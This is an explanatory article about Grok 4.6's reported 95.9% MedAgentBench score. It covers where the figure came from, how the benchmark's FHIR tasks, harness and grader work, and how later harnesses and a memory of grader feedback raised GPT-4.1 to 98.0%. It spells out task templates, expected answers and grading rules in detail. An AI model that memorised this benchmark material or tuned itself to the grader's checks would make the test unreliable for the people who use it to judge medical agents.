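# Grok 4.6's 95.9% score on MedAgentBench

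## What was reported about Grok 4.6 in August 2026?

Grok 4.6 is a large language model from SpaceXAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded as xAI. In August 2026 Musk announced that the model led on MedAgentBench, a Stanford University test of how well AI systems look up patient information and place orders in a simulated hospital record system. In an evaluation dated 17 August, Grok 4.6 completed 95.9% of the tasks correctly on the first attempt, while GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, completed 94.7%.

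The Russian technology site iXBT gave these figures on 18 August in *Grok 4.6 Илона Маска обошел GPT-5.6 Sol и всех остальных конкурентов* ("Elon Musk's Grok 4.6 beat GPT-5.6 Sol and all other competitors"). It also reported that Grok 4.6's results were stable over repeated runs and that the model scored 2.5 percentage points above its predecessor, Grok 4.5, which puts Grok 4.5 at about 93.4%.

### The terms behind the score

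MedAgentBench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks marked in a fixed way so that researchers can compare models. It has 300 tasks of ten types, set in a virtual electronic health record (EHR). Hospitals use EHR software to store patients' results, diagnoses and orders, and clinicians use it to place new orders. Because the benchmark's EHR is virtual, a wrong order harms nobody. A Stanford team that includes physicians built MedAgentBench because, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*, hospitals need to know that AI agents can do the work before clinicians rely on them.

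The systems in question are agents, which are language models that work towards a goal by taking actions with tools, step by step, and reading the results, whereas a chatbot replies with text. If a clinician asks for a patient's latest potassium result and wants a replacement dose ordered if the level is low, the agent needs more than knowledge about potassium to pass. It has to find the right patient, request the result from the EHR, read the number, compare it with the threshold, work out the dose and file the order. BloodGPT, a vendor that has run its own medical system on the benchmark, describes the tasks similarly.

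A language model only produces text, so other software, called the harness, has to carry out those steps. The harness gives the model its instructions, tools and memory, limits the number of steps, turns the model's output into requests to the EHR and returns the replies. The same model can score differently in different harnesses, so a MedAgentBench score reflects both the model and the harness. A comparison between two models means little unless the reader knows which harness each one used.

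The 95.9% is a pass@1 score, the share of tasks that a model completes correctly on a single attempt. Evaluators sometimes run the whole set several times and average the results, and this score is probably an average of at least three runs, unless the evaluator used only part of the 300-task set. If the evaluator marked each task right or wrong, one run could produce 95.7% (287 correct) or 96.0% (288 correct) but nothing in between. Two runs cannot average 95.9% either, but three can, with 863 correct out of 900. GPT-5.6 Sol's 94.7% could come from a single run with 284 correct or from an average, so it is unclear whether the two models had the same number of attempts.

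The remark about stable results could mean that the overall percentage hardly moved from run to run, or that the model succeeded on the same tasks each time. Evaluators measure the second kind of stability with pass^k, the share of tasks completed correctly in all of k separate attempts. A model's overall score can be steady even when the tasks it completes vary between runs. The Stanford group HealthRex publishes both measures for a different benchmark, on which GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged 46.3% over three runs with a standard deviation of 1.2 points but completed 28.0% of the tasks in all three.

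Such a gap has to be smaller when scores are near the top of the scale. If Grok 4.6 did make 37 errors over three runs of 300 tasks, the errors affected between 13 and 37 different tasks. It would then have completed between 87.7% and 95.7% of the tasks in all three runs. That range is still fairly wide for software that places medical orders, and iXBT's wording does not narrow it.

### The models

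SpaceXAI and xAI are the same company, and iXBT used the older name, xAI. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, and the AI business changed its name in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). A footnote in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), the technical document released with the model, states that SpaceXAI is a trade name of XAI LLC and that the two names are interchangeable.

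SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. It pitched the model more as a tool for coding and agentic work than as a consumer chatbot, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes it as a development of Grok 4.5 focused on long-running agents and more ambitious interactive and visual work. The company's engineers gave the new model a longer supplemental training run. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, on office work, general coding and specialised settings such as computer-aided design. Their list is open-ended but doesn't mention medicine, so a high score on MedAgentBench would more likely reflect general skill with tools than training aimed at hospitals.

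GPT-5.6 Sol is the largest of three models that OpenAI released together. The others are Terra, for everyday work, and Luna, which is cheaper. OpenAI first gave Sol to a group of trusted partners on 26 June (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). It released Sol generally on 9 July and promoted it for coding, knowledge work, cybersecurity and science (OpenAI, 2026, *GPT-5.6*). Like Grok 4.6, Sol is a general model and not a medical product.

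By the date of the evaluation, two different models were called GPT-5.6 Sol. On 6 August, OpenAI put an updated version into ChatGPT but kept the July version in its coding tool, Codex, and its ChatGPT Work service. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) distinguishes the two by month. iXBT did not specify which one it meant, so either version could have scored the 94.7%.

Independent testing makes a close result between the two companies' models plausible. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Grok 4.6 at 61 on its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine benchmarks, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and five points above Grok 4.5. Two Anthropic models scored higher, Claude Opus 5 at 63 and Claude Fable 5 at 62. According to iXBT's headline, Grok 4.6 beat all other competitors, but iXBT gave a score for only one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol. It is unknown whether the MedAgentBench evaluator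 tested either Claude model.

All of these models have since had successors, so the August ranking reflects only that month. IBTimes UK reported that by 10 November OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, and Musk was preparing a limited release of Grok 4.8.

### Where the figure comes from

iXBT attributed the claim to Musk. Searches in English, Russian and Chinese turn up no other report of it, no copy of Musk's post and no results page from whoever ran the test. The whole public record of the score is thus four short paragraphs on a news site.

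Musk publicised other Grok 4.6 results that week by quoting posts from the X account XFreeze. One, on 20 August, was about a tie for first place on an index of agentic ability (24/7 Wall St., *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark*, 2026). Another, a day later, was about first place on the coding test CursorBench (24/7 Wall St., *Grok 4.6 tops CursorBench at $2.81 per task, far below rivals*, 2026). The MedAgentBench figure may have spread the same way, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

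Those other scores come from known evaluators. Artificial Analysis compiles the agentic index. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran CursorBench, and it had a stake in the outcome because SpaceXAI had acquired it and developed Grok 4.6 with it. For MedAgentBench, a reader cannot tell whether the evaluator was a Stanford group, a commercial testing firm, SpaceXAI itself or an enthusiast with access to the models.

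SpaceXAI revised the Grok 4.6 model card on 17 August, the date of the reported evaluation, but the card does not mention MedAgentBench, even in its references or its list of 14 outside evaluation partners. The revision added results for one engineering test, updated those for a search test and corrected several others. The card's 39 evaluation entries cover coding, office work, engineering, AI research, search, cybersecurity, biology and safety. The closest to MedAgentBench are tests of virology and laboratory protocols, which SpaceXAI includes mainly to check for weapons risk, and a set of conversations about self-harm. The card also mentions medicine in a warning against high-stakes decisions without human oversight. The results table in the release announcement covers ten tests, none of them medical.

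SpaceXAI's two main documents on Grok 4.6 give neither the MedAgentBench score nor the test conditions. This does not show that the score is wrong, since an outside group could easily have run the benchmark after the model's release, and companies leave many results out of their model cards.

The card does give most of those conditions for other benchmarks. APEX-Agents, a test of long professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, is a useful comparison because its score is also pass@1.

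| Detail | APEX-Agents, from SpaceXAI | MedAgentBench, from iXBT |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Mercor | Not stated |
| Harness | Mercor's | Not stated |
| Thinking effort | High for Grok 4.6, maximum for GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated |
| Number of runs | Not stated | Not stated |
| Models with a published score | Nine | Two, plus Grok 4.5 by subtraction |

Thinking effort controls how much reasoning a model does before it acts. SpaceXAI gives results for Grok 4.6 at high and extra-high effort on four tests. The higher setting added 0.6, 0.9 and 1.1 points on three of them, and 7.0 points on EEBench, a test of circuit design. Running models at different effort settings could therefore create or hide a lead of 1.2 points.

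On several tests in the card, Grok 4.6 ran in Grok Build, SpaceXAI's own coding agent, while competing models ran in their makers' harnesses. This is defensible if the aim is to show each model at its best, but it compares models together with their harnesses. Nobody outside the evaluation knows whether the MedAgentBench comparison did the same or ran both models in one harness.

Scores that BloodGPT collected for its own promotional report show how much a harness can matter on this benchmark. BloodGPT lists 98.0% for a system by Chen and colleagues that added a memory to GPT-4.1, a much older OpenAI model, and reports 100% for its own product over five runs. Both figures are higher than Grok 4.6's, so Grok's first place can hold only among the entries that the August evaluator chose to compare. BloodGPT also lists a second version of MedAgentBench, on which the same GPT-4.1 system scored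 88.7%. iXBT did not specify which version Grok 4.6 was tested on.

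## What does MedAgentBench ask a model to do, and how is it graded?

Yixing Jiang, Kameron Black and colleagues at Stanford University released MedAgentBench in January 2025, and the journal *NEJM AI* later published their study. Most medical benchmarks at the time consisted of written questions. Language models already did well on the US medical licensing exam, according to Stanford HAI. MultiMedQA, a well-known collection of medical questions, is now mostly saturated, meaning leading models score too close to the top for it to distinguish them. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to MultiMedQA's focus on recalling basic medical knowledge.

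Two internal medicine physicians wrote MedAgentBench's tasks, which are the kind a doctor might delegate to an assistant with access to the electronic health record, such as finding a test result or ordering a referral. The best of the twelve models that the Stanford team first tested completed about 70% of the tasks.

### The patients and their records

The records come from real patients in STARR, Stanford's research data repository, with identifying details removed and dates shifted. Stanford ML Group's *What is MedAgentBench?* describes 100 patients with an average age of 58, 47% of them female. Their records go back to November 2018, five years before the tasks' simulated date of 13 November 2023.

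| Record type | What it holds | Number of records |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Laboratory results and vital signs | 563,426 |
| Procedure | Procedure orders | 124,969 |
| Condition | Diagnoses | 74,821 |
| MedicationRequest | Medication orders | 21,991 |
| Total | | 785,207 |

The four types add up to the full total, so the only other data in the simulated EHR are basic details such as names and dates of birth. It has no separate clinical notes, imaging reports or allergy lists. Each patient still has nearly 7,900 records on average, so an agent has to search for what it needs rather than read the whole chart.

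In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark's record server themselves and found 695 patient entries, more than the 100 in Stanford's description. The 300 tasks name only 98 of these patients, and a search has to pick them out from the other entries.

### FHIR, GET and POST

The simulated EHR stores its data in FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard format and set of web requests that health record systems use to exchange data. FHIR breaks a patient's record into small units called resources, each with a fixed type. For example, one potassium result is an Observation, and one prescription is a MedicationRequest. Each resource identifies the patient by number and uses a code for the item it records, such as a test or drug. The code identifies a potassium test whether its name is written as "K", "potassium" or "serum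 potassium".

Programs communicate with a FHIR server through web requests, and MedAgentBench uses two kinds. A GET request reads from the record. It specifies a resource type and search terms, such as a patient number and a test code, and the server returns whatever matches. A POST request is meant to add to the record. Its payload is the new resource written in JSON, a text format for structured data. On an ordinary FHIR server, a valid POST request for a referral creates that referral.

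The agent has nine functions, each for one kind of request. Chen, Postelnik and colleagues later rebuilt the harness and made each function a separate tool. Their list of tools in *MedAgentBench v2* shows what the functions cover.

| Function | Request | Resource type |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a patient | GET | Patient |
| Search laboratory results | GET | Observation |
| Search vital signs | GET | Observation |
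| Search diagnoses | GET | Condition |
| Search procedures | GET | Procedure |
| Search medication orders | GET | MedicationRequest |
| Record vital signs | POST | Observation |
| Order a medication | POST | MedicationRequest |
| Order a test or referral | POST | ServiceRequest |

None of the functions searches for existing orders for tests or referrals, and the server holds no ServiceRequest resources. Before ordering a blood test, an agent therefore cannot check whether a colleague has already requested it, as a careful clinician might.

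### Ten categories of task

Five of the ten categories contain query tasks, which only require the agent to read information. The other five contain action tasks, which require the agent to change the record, although in three of these categories the change depends on a test result or its date.

| Category | Task | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a patient's record number from a name and date of birth | Query |
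| 2 | Work out a patient's age | Query |
| 3 | Record a blood pressure reading | Action |
| 4 | Report the latest magnesium level from the past 24 hours | Query |
| 5 | Check magnesium and order a replacement dose if it is low | Action |
| 6 | Average the blood glucose readings from the past 24 hours | Query |
| 7 | Report the latest blood glucose reading | Query |
| 8 | Order a referral to orthopaedic surgery | Action |
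| 9 | Check potassium and, if it is low, order a replacement dose and a repeat test | Action |
| 10 | Report the latest HbA1c and order a new test if it is over a year old | Action |

HbA1c, in the last category, is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous few months.

Each category has 30 tasks, according to both Bellibatlu and colleagues and *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026), so there are 150 query tasks and 150 action tasks. Stanford ML Group's published scores are consistent with an even split. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, the best of the early models, completed 85.33% of the query tasks and 54.00% of the action tasks, and its overall score of 69.67% is the unweighted average of the two.

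The developers also sorted the tasks by difficulty, counting one step as easy, two as medium and three or more as hard. Chen and colleagues list categories 5, 6, 9 and 10 as needing at least three tool calls. Even the hard tasks are short compared with much hospital work.

Each category is in effect a single task template repeated with different patients, so the 300 tasks contain only ten different problems. A model that misunderstands one template can lose up to 30 tasks, or 10 percentage points. Grok 4.6's reported score implies about 12 errors per run, which could all come from one category.

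Tests of small models by Bellibatlu and colleagues show that results can vary widely by task template. With little randomness in its output, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B passed every attempt at recording a blood pressure and failed every attempt at a referral. Under the same conditions, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B failed every blood pressure attempt and passed 58% of its referral attempts. Each figure comes from ten tasks with five attempts at each.

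The benchmark also requires less ordering than its number of action tasks suggests. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports that only three of the 300 tasks call for a medication order. The two medication categories contain 60 tasks, and in the other 57 the patient does not qualify for a dose, so the agent should order nothing. The study added 15 magnesium and potassium tasks to get more cases.

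So a model that never prescribed anything would lose at most one percentage point for missed medication orders. Bellibatlu and colleagues saw similar behavior in Qwen3-4B, which placed no orders in any of its attempts at ten potassium tasks. It still passed 46% of the attempts at one setting and 40% at another, because withholding the order was correct for those patients.

The blood pressure and referral categories always require a POST request, which gives 60 tasks. The three medication orders bring the total to 63, and the HbA1c category could add up to 30 more. So 63 to 93 of the 300 tasks, fewer than a third, require the agent to write to the record. The remaining action tasks test restraint, which matters because an unnecessary dose of potassium can harm a patient. But a high score is much stronger evidence that a model can read a record and leave it unchanged when appropriate than that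 it can prescribe.

### One run, step by step

At the start of a run, the harness gives the model a prompt with everything it will need except the patient's data: the format of the permitted actions, descriptions of the nine functions, the instruction, phrased as a clinician might, and a short passage of hospital context.

The context supplies facts that staff at a particular hospital would know or could look up. Depending on the task, it gives the current date and time, the EHR's code for a test, the code for the drug to order, the dosing rule or the required answer format. Without it, a model with excellent medical knowledge could fail because it lacked a code specific to this EHR, such as "K" for potassium.

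In each round that follows, the model either sends a GET request, sends a POST request or finishes with an answer. The harness passes a GET request to the server and adds the returned records to the conversation for the model to read before its next action. After a POST request, the harness returns a message that the order succeeded.

The model fails a task if it has not finished within eight rounds. It also fails if its output does not match any of the permitted actions, because the harness then ends the run. If it sends a POST request with a badly formed payload, however, it can correct the payload and try again.

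Eight rounds are enough for every category if the agent works efficiently. The longest path, for a low potassium level, takes one GET request, two POST requests and a final answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues examined 72 runs in which Llama-3.1-8B placed no order, although it had placed one in another run of the same task. Only four reached the round limit, and in 61 the model declared that it had finished.

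The limit on rounds matters more in the second version of the benchmark, which has ten new categories. On two of them, an agent has to page through long search results, and running out of rounds was the most common reason for failure among the proprietary models that Moll and colleagues tested. If Grok 4.6 was tested on this version, some of its errors could have the same cause.

### The potassium task

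Category 9 combines most of what the benchmark tests. The agent must check a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is low, order replacement potassium according to the dosing instructions, along with a blood test for 8 am the next day. The follow-up test makes clinical sense because potassium helps regulate the heartbeat, and too little or too much can be dangerous.

The context sets the threshold at 3.5 milliequivalents per litre (mEq/L), a unit doctors use for dissolved salts. For every 0.1 below the threshold, the agent should order 10 mEq of oral potassium. The context also supplies codes for finding past results ("K"), for the drug (40032-917-01) and for ordering the repeat test (2823-3). The code 2823-3 comes from LOINC, an international catalogue of laboratory tests and measurements.

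Take an invented patient, S0000001, whose latest level is 3.2. The agent first requests the patient's potassium results:

```
GET /fhir/Observation?patient=S0000001&code=K
```

The server may return many results from the past five years, and the agent has to pick the most recent by date. It finds 3.2, which is below 3.5, so it has to place both orders. The shortfall is 0.3, or three steps of 0.1, and the dose follows:

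(3.5 − 3.2) ÷ 0.1 × 10 mEq = 30 mEq

The agent next sends the medication order. In simplified form, without the names of the coding systems, the request looks like this:

```
POST /fhir/MedicationRequest
{
  "resourceType": "MedicationRequest",
  "status": "active",
  "intent": "order",
  "subject": {"reference": "Patient/S0000001"},
  "authoredOn": "2023-11-13T10:15:00+00:00",
  "medicationCodeableConcept": {
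    "coding": [{"code": "40032-917-01"}]
  },
  "dosageInstruction": [{
    "route": {"text": "oral"},
    "doseAndRate": [{
      "doseQuantity": {"value": 30, "unit": "mEq"}
    }]
  }]
}
```

A second POST request orders the blood test for the following morning:

```
POST /fhir/ServiceRequest
{
  "resourceType": "ServiceRequest",
  "status": "active",
  "intent": "order",
  "subject": {"reference": "Patient/S0000001"},
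  "authoredOn": "2023-11-13T10:15:00+00:00",
  "code": {
    "coding": [{"code": "2823-3"}]
  },
  "occurrenceDateTime": "2023-11-14T08:00:00+00:00"
}
```

Finally, the agent finishes and reports the level it found, 3.2.

The grader, a program that marks the finished run, looks up the patient's potassium level, works out which orders the rule requires, and compares them with the agent's requests. For this patient, the agent must have sent two orders, each to the right address on the server. The first must contain the right drug and a dose of 30 mEq, and the second must contain the right test for the next morning. An agent would fail if it ordered 20 mEq, or if it ordered the correct dose but not the blood test.

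For a patient with a normal potassium level, the correct run is much shorter. Chen and colleagues quote the reasoning of an agent that found a level of 4.1, concluded that the patient needed neither potassium nor a follow-up test, and reported the number. The grader requires exactly this, although the instruction could be read another way.

### How the grader decides

For query tasks, the grader compares the model's answer with a reference solution, which gets the correct value from the same server using searches that return up to 5,000 records. The score can therefore depend on how many records the harness lets the model retrieve. Chen and colleagues limited their agent's searches to 200 results to save computing costs, and they acknowledge that it may have failed some tasks because it didn't see all the data the grader used.

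The answer must also be formatted as a list, in which the number 10 does not match the text "10". Where a result is missing, the expected answer is usually −1. Chen and colleagues observed that the original grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their structure. A hospital would have some reason to care about format, since other software may have to read the output, but a clinician reading the answer on a screen would not notice the difference.

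For action tasks, the grader applies hand-written rules to the POST requests, checking the proposed payload against the order a correct agent would have placed. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, the result depends only on the request in three of the five action categories.

The rules are strict about codes and destinations but not about wording. Referrals labeled "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and "Orthopedic surgery referral" can both pass if they have the same procedure code. Codes matter because software uses them to find values in a patient's record. In three runs of one task, Llama-3.1-8B recorded the same blood pressure reading of 118/77 in three different ways. One put the upper value under the code for the lower one, so software that later searched for the patient's lower value would have found 118.

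The original MedAgentBench gives no partial credit, so a model that gets ten details of a task right and one wrong fails the task. *MedicalRSI* (2026), a study of agents that learn from their own failures, reports partial scores alongside the usual success rate. In one of its newer tasks, the agent has to respond to a high potassium level with a heart tracing and a repeat blood test, and the grader makes 11 checks.

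The harness never sends the agent's POST requests to the server. It only checks that the payload is readable JSON and then sends the agent a message that the order succeeded. Bellibatlu and colleagues confirmed this in their own runs, in which agents sent 189 payloads for tests and referrals while the server's count of such orders stayed at zero.

Jiang and colleagues kept the record unchanged for practical reasons. If agents could change it, each run would alter the data for the next one, and the team would have to reset the server, which takes about 90 seconds to start. With a fixed record, every model works with the same data in every task. The benchmark is also easier to repeat, which helps explain why so many groups have used it.

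The drawback is that the agent receives false feedback. Bellibatlu and colleagues sent one referral to two addresses on the real server. The server created the order at the correct address and rejected it at the more general one, but the benchmark's harness would have reported success in both cases. In a hospital, the error message would give the agent a chance to correct the mistake, but in MedAgentBench the agent never receives it, so it carries on and fails the task.

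An agent also cannot verify its own work. If it orders potassium and then searches the patient's medication orders, it will not find the new one, and it might reasonably order the drug again. The benchmark therefore cannot measure how well a model recovers from a rejected order or confirms that an accepted one is in place. As a partial remedy, Bellibatlu and colleagues suggest that the server could reject invalid requests, since a rejected request changes nothing and needs no reset.

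Their results do not suggest that the false feedback inflates scores. The grader passed 251 of 1,000 runs, and none of these had sent an order to an address the server would refuse.

### Why models get one attempt

Jiang and colleagues chose pass@1, which scores a single attempt at each task, because one wrong action can have serious consequences in medicine. Some benchmarks for other kinds of work count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. That is reasonable when someone can discard the failed attempts, but a hospital cannot undo a harmful order after a patient has received the drug.

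Bellibatlu and colleagues agree that one wrong action matters, but argue that evaluators should therefore run each task several times, because a single attempt cannot show whether the error would recur. They ran Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 50 action tasks, five times each with identical inputs. At the more random of two settings, Llama placed an order at least once in 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 22 of those tasks, the grade was the same in all five runs, so the score did not reflect the differences.

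The evidence is weak for a model like Grok 4.6, because both models in the study were small and the researchers compressed them to run on a single consumer graphics card. They passed between 18% and 31% of their runs, depending on the model and setting. Nearly all the hidden variation was between one wrong order and another. When a model passed a task on all five runs, it never changed what it ordered, only the label on the order. A pass in MedAgentBench therefore seems fairly informative about the order itself, while a failure could be anything from a misplaced referral to the wrong drug.

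### What the tasks exercise and what they leave out

The benchmark mainly tests whether a model can follow a procedure accurately in a record system. The model has to find the right records among thousands and check their dates, since a magnesium level from last week does not count as a result from the past 24 hours. It also has to do simple arithmetic to calculate ages, averages and doses. In conditional tasks, it must act only when the patient meets the condition. Its requests and answers must always follow an exact format.

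A clinician who delegated such work would want an agent to have these skills. Later work on the harness showed that better instructions and tools can compensate for weaknesses in several of them.

Medical judgement plays a much smaller part. No task requires a diagnosis, and the context specifies the drug and the dosing rule. Before giving potassium, a doctor would normally consider the patient's kidney function, since failing kidneys can let potassium build up to dangerous levels. The dosing rule in category 9 does not mention the kidneys. An agent that withheld the dose from a patient with kidney failure and asked for a doctor's opinion would fail the task.

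MedAgentBench also has no clinical notes, which removes another large part of the work. Doctors record much of their reasoning in free text, including why they stopped a drug or what a patient refused. Moll and colleagues say benchmarks of this kind may miss features of real clinical settings, including large volumes of free text, incomplete or contradictory records, non-standard local codes and connections between several computer systems. All the patients in MedAgentBench come from one institution, so the score doesn't measure how well a model would work with another hospital's records.

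The agent also works alone from a single instruction. It cannot ask the doctor to clarify, check a plan with a pharmacist or hand a problem to a nurse. Much hospital work depends on exchanges like these, and some of an assistant's most important decisions are about when to interrupt someone.

Jiang, Black and Jonathan Chen, the senior author of the original study, also worked on the second version, whose paper discusses the limits of both. One concern is that the instructions are often too explicit, spelling out conditions that a busy clinician would leave unsaid. A real request might be as short as "go run some labs", which could mean a full set of tests to one doctor and a repeat of the abnormal ones to another. Chen and colleagues regard interpreting such requests reliably as an open problem.

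## How did scores rise from 70% to above 90%?

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve language models in a deliberately simple harness. Models had to write each request as plain text, with nothing else in the reply. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 came first, completing 209 of the 300 tasks (about 70%). The table shows six of the twelve models. Tasks that need at least three steps are the hardest.

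| Model | Overall | Query tasks | Action tasks | Hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 69.67% | 85.33% | 54.00% | 23.33% |
| GPT-4o | 64.00% | 72.00% | 56.00% | 33.33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.00% | 52.67% | 71.33% | 63.33% |
| Llama 3.3 | 46.33% | 50.00% | 42.67% | 46.67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38.33% | 34.00% | 42.67% | 5.56% |
| Mistral v0.3 | 4.00% | 8.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

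Claude completed all of the easiest tasks. The published percentages imply that 90 tasks counted as hardest, and Claude completed only 21 of them, so 69 of its 91 failures were in this group.

Llama 3.3, a free model that did much worse overall, completed twice as many of these tasks as Claude, and Gemini 1.5 Pro completed nearly three times as many. Differences in general reasoning ability would not produce that order. A more likely explanation is that a few task templates contain a condition that can be read in two ways, and a model that chose the wrong reading lost up to 30 tasks at once.

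### Failures of format

Many other failures were largely formatting errors that had little to do with medicine or reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced invalid actions in 54% of its runs, or about 162 tasks. An invalid action ends the run, so these errors account for most of the model's 185 failures. The model typically wrapped its request in the markers that programmers use to set off code from ordinary text, although the prompt prohibited any extra text. Jiang and colleagues had programmed the harness to strip one kind of marker from the output of Gemini models, but this did not fix the problem.

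Another common error was to answer in a sentence. Asked for a patient's latest HbA1c, a model would find the right value and report it in words, while the grader expected a bare number in a list.

Errors like these are very weak evidence of whether a model can do the underlying work, and ordinary software can prevent many of them. Jiang and colleagues presented their harness as a baseline and invited developers to build better ones, as long as they used the same functions and stayed within eight rounds.

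### GPT-4.1 in a new harness

Chen and colleagues took up that invitation in *MedAgentBench v2*, published in the proceedings of the 2026 Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing. They used GPT-4.1 as the model throughout and rebuilt the software around it. Each change addressed a type of failure they had seen in the original agent.

| Problem | Change to the harness |
|---|---|
| Models wrote web requests by hand and made syntax errors | A ready-made tool for each kind of FHIR request |
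| Models made mistakes in averages and time differences | A calculator that runs short Python expressions |
| Correct answers had the wrong type or structure | A finish tool that enforces the type, with examples of good and bad answers |
| Models misread conditions and acted too early | Instructions to restate the request, write a plan and check every precondition |

With these changes, GPT-4.1 completed 273 of the 300 original tasks (91.0%). Chen and colleagues credit the calculator for a noticeable rise in scores in the category that asks for an average. They did not publish a test of each change on its own, so it is unclear how much the others contributed.

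The rise from 69.67% to 91.0% also involves a change of model, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 to GPT-4.1. The best source for a GPT-4.1 baseline is *GRASP*, which ran the model without any learned instructions. GPT-4.1 completed 45.5% of the test tasks, and only 0.3% of tasks from categories that *GRASP* had set aside as a separate check. These figures may understate how well GPT-4.1 would do in the original harness, where the older GPT-4o scored 64.00%. Even so, the new harness seems to have raised GPT-4.1's score by at least 20 points, and perhaps by twice that.

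Some of the gain came from fitting the harness to this benchmark. The new instructions include a rule for requests like "if X, then do Y, and also do Z", which is close to the wording of the potassium task. One sample answer pairs a number with a timestamp, as the HbA1c task requires. This is normal engineering, and a hospital would also tune an agent to its own requests. But the 91.0% is a score on tasks the developers had already studied, whereas a model tested in a general-purpose harness gets no benchmark-specific help.

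### The memory experiment

Chen and colleagues then gave the agent a memory of its mistakes. After a failed task, a language model received the task description, the agent's response, the grader's output and the current instructions. It had to write a note of one to three sentences, starting with the words "when asked", that would correct the main mistake. The harness added each note to the agent's instructions for all later tasks. GPT-4.1's weights, the numbers set during training, stayed the same.

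One note covered patients with no HbA1c result on file. It told the agent to treat a missing result like one more than a year old, so the agent should answer −1 and order a new test.

With memory, the agent's score rose from 91.0% to 98.0%. It completed every task in the potassium and HbA1c categories, the two where Chen and colleagues had found the instructions ambiguous.

To build the memory, they randomly selected five tasks from each category where the agent had failed, and they kept the remaining tasks for testing. They do not state whether the 98.0% covers all 300 tasks or only the test tasks, but it very probably means 294 of all 300, including the ones whose failures had produced the notes. For the four categories that need three or more tool calls, they report 96.67%. Those categories contain 120 tasks, and 116 out of 120 is 96.67%. If they had left out five tasks from each category,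 100 would remain, and no whole number out of 100 gives that percentage.

Leaving those tasks out would barely change the score. Suppose there were 50 of them, the most the procedure allows, and the agent passed them all the second time. It would then have completed 244 of the other 250, or 97.6%.

A more serious limitation is that the training and test tasks came from the same ten templates. A note about missing HbA1c results, written after a training task, applies equally to test tasks from the same template. The model that wrote the notes had also seen what the grader required. The experiment shows that an agent can learn an institution's rules from a few corrections, which would be useful in a hospital. It is much weaker evidence that the agent would handle a new kind of request.

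Chen and colleagues did see one sign that a note could help with tasks it didn't mention. After the HbA1c note was added, the agent stopped ordering follow-up potassium tests for patients with normal levels. They suggest that the agent had learned how these users phrase conditional instructions. That is possible, but they describe a single rerun, and a language model can interpret an ambiguous sentence differently by chance.

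This kind of memory does not help in every harness. In *GRASP*, GPT-4.1 scored 45.3% with a memory modelled on the one in v2, practically the same as without one. The notes in v2 were added to instructions and tools that had already removed most of the simpler errors.

### The 300 new tasks

Chen and colleagues created 300 new tasks to test whether their agent had merely learned the old ones. One co-author gave OpenAI's o3 the full records of two patients, the list of tools and ten of the original tasks, and asked it for new tasks. An internal medicine physician rated o3's tasks and chose the ten most clinically relevant. The team then made 30 versions of each by changing the patient. Another co-author, who had not seen the new tasks, ran the agent on them without modifying it.

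The new tasks mostly involve more decisions than the old ones. In one, the agent must check whether a urinary catheter has been in place for more than 48 hours without an order to remove it, and if so request its removal. In another, it must make sure every patient on an opioid also has a prescription for naloxone, which reverses an overdose. In a third, it follows a protocol for thyroid results and may have to start a drug, order repeat tests, or both.

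The agent completed 266 of the 300 tasks, or 88.67%. Chen and colleagues do not say whether the memory was on. Either way, the result is close to the 91.0% on the original tasks, which suggests that most of the improvement was not specific to those tasks.

The new tasks have more steps but less ambiguous wording, so they are not necessarily harder. In *GRASP*, GPT-4.1 without learned instructions completed 70.5% of the new test tasks, compared with 45.5% of the old ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash did worse on the new tasks, completing 20.4% of them compared with 47.7% of the old ones.

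The agent's remaining errors on the new tasks were varied:

- It failed to cancel a duplicate order for heparin, a blood thinner, because it did not know that in FHIR a cancellation is a new entry for the same drug with a different status.
- Asked to stop all drugs that can disturb a particular heart rhythm, it cancelled one order for ondansetron but missed another that named the drug only in free text.
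- When a patient had no heart rate readings, it answered with one −1 where the grader expected two, one for each time period.

Only the last of these is a formatting issue. The ondansetron error could leave a patient on a drug that a doctor had meant to stop.

Each task took the agent between 8 and 21 seconds on average, depending on the category, and cost between 1.4 and 6.7 US cents.

### Comparing 98.0% with Grok 4.6's 95.9%

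The 98.0% was in print months before SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6, so Grok's score was not a record even in August 2026.

GPT-4.1 scored 98.0% in a system whose developers had studied the benchmark's failures and whose instructions contained corrections based on the grader's output, so its higher score does not show that it is the better model. Nobody has published the harness behind Grok's 95.9%. If it was a plain one, Grok reached a level without corrections that GPT-4.1 reached only with them, and the fairer comparison would be with GPT-4.1's 91.0% or its much lower scores in simpler harnesses. If the evaluator used the v2 harness with its memory, Grok did slightly worse than a much older model. A plain harness seems far more likely, since an evaluator who wants to compare models has little reason to add a memory written for GPT-4.1.

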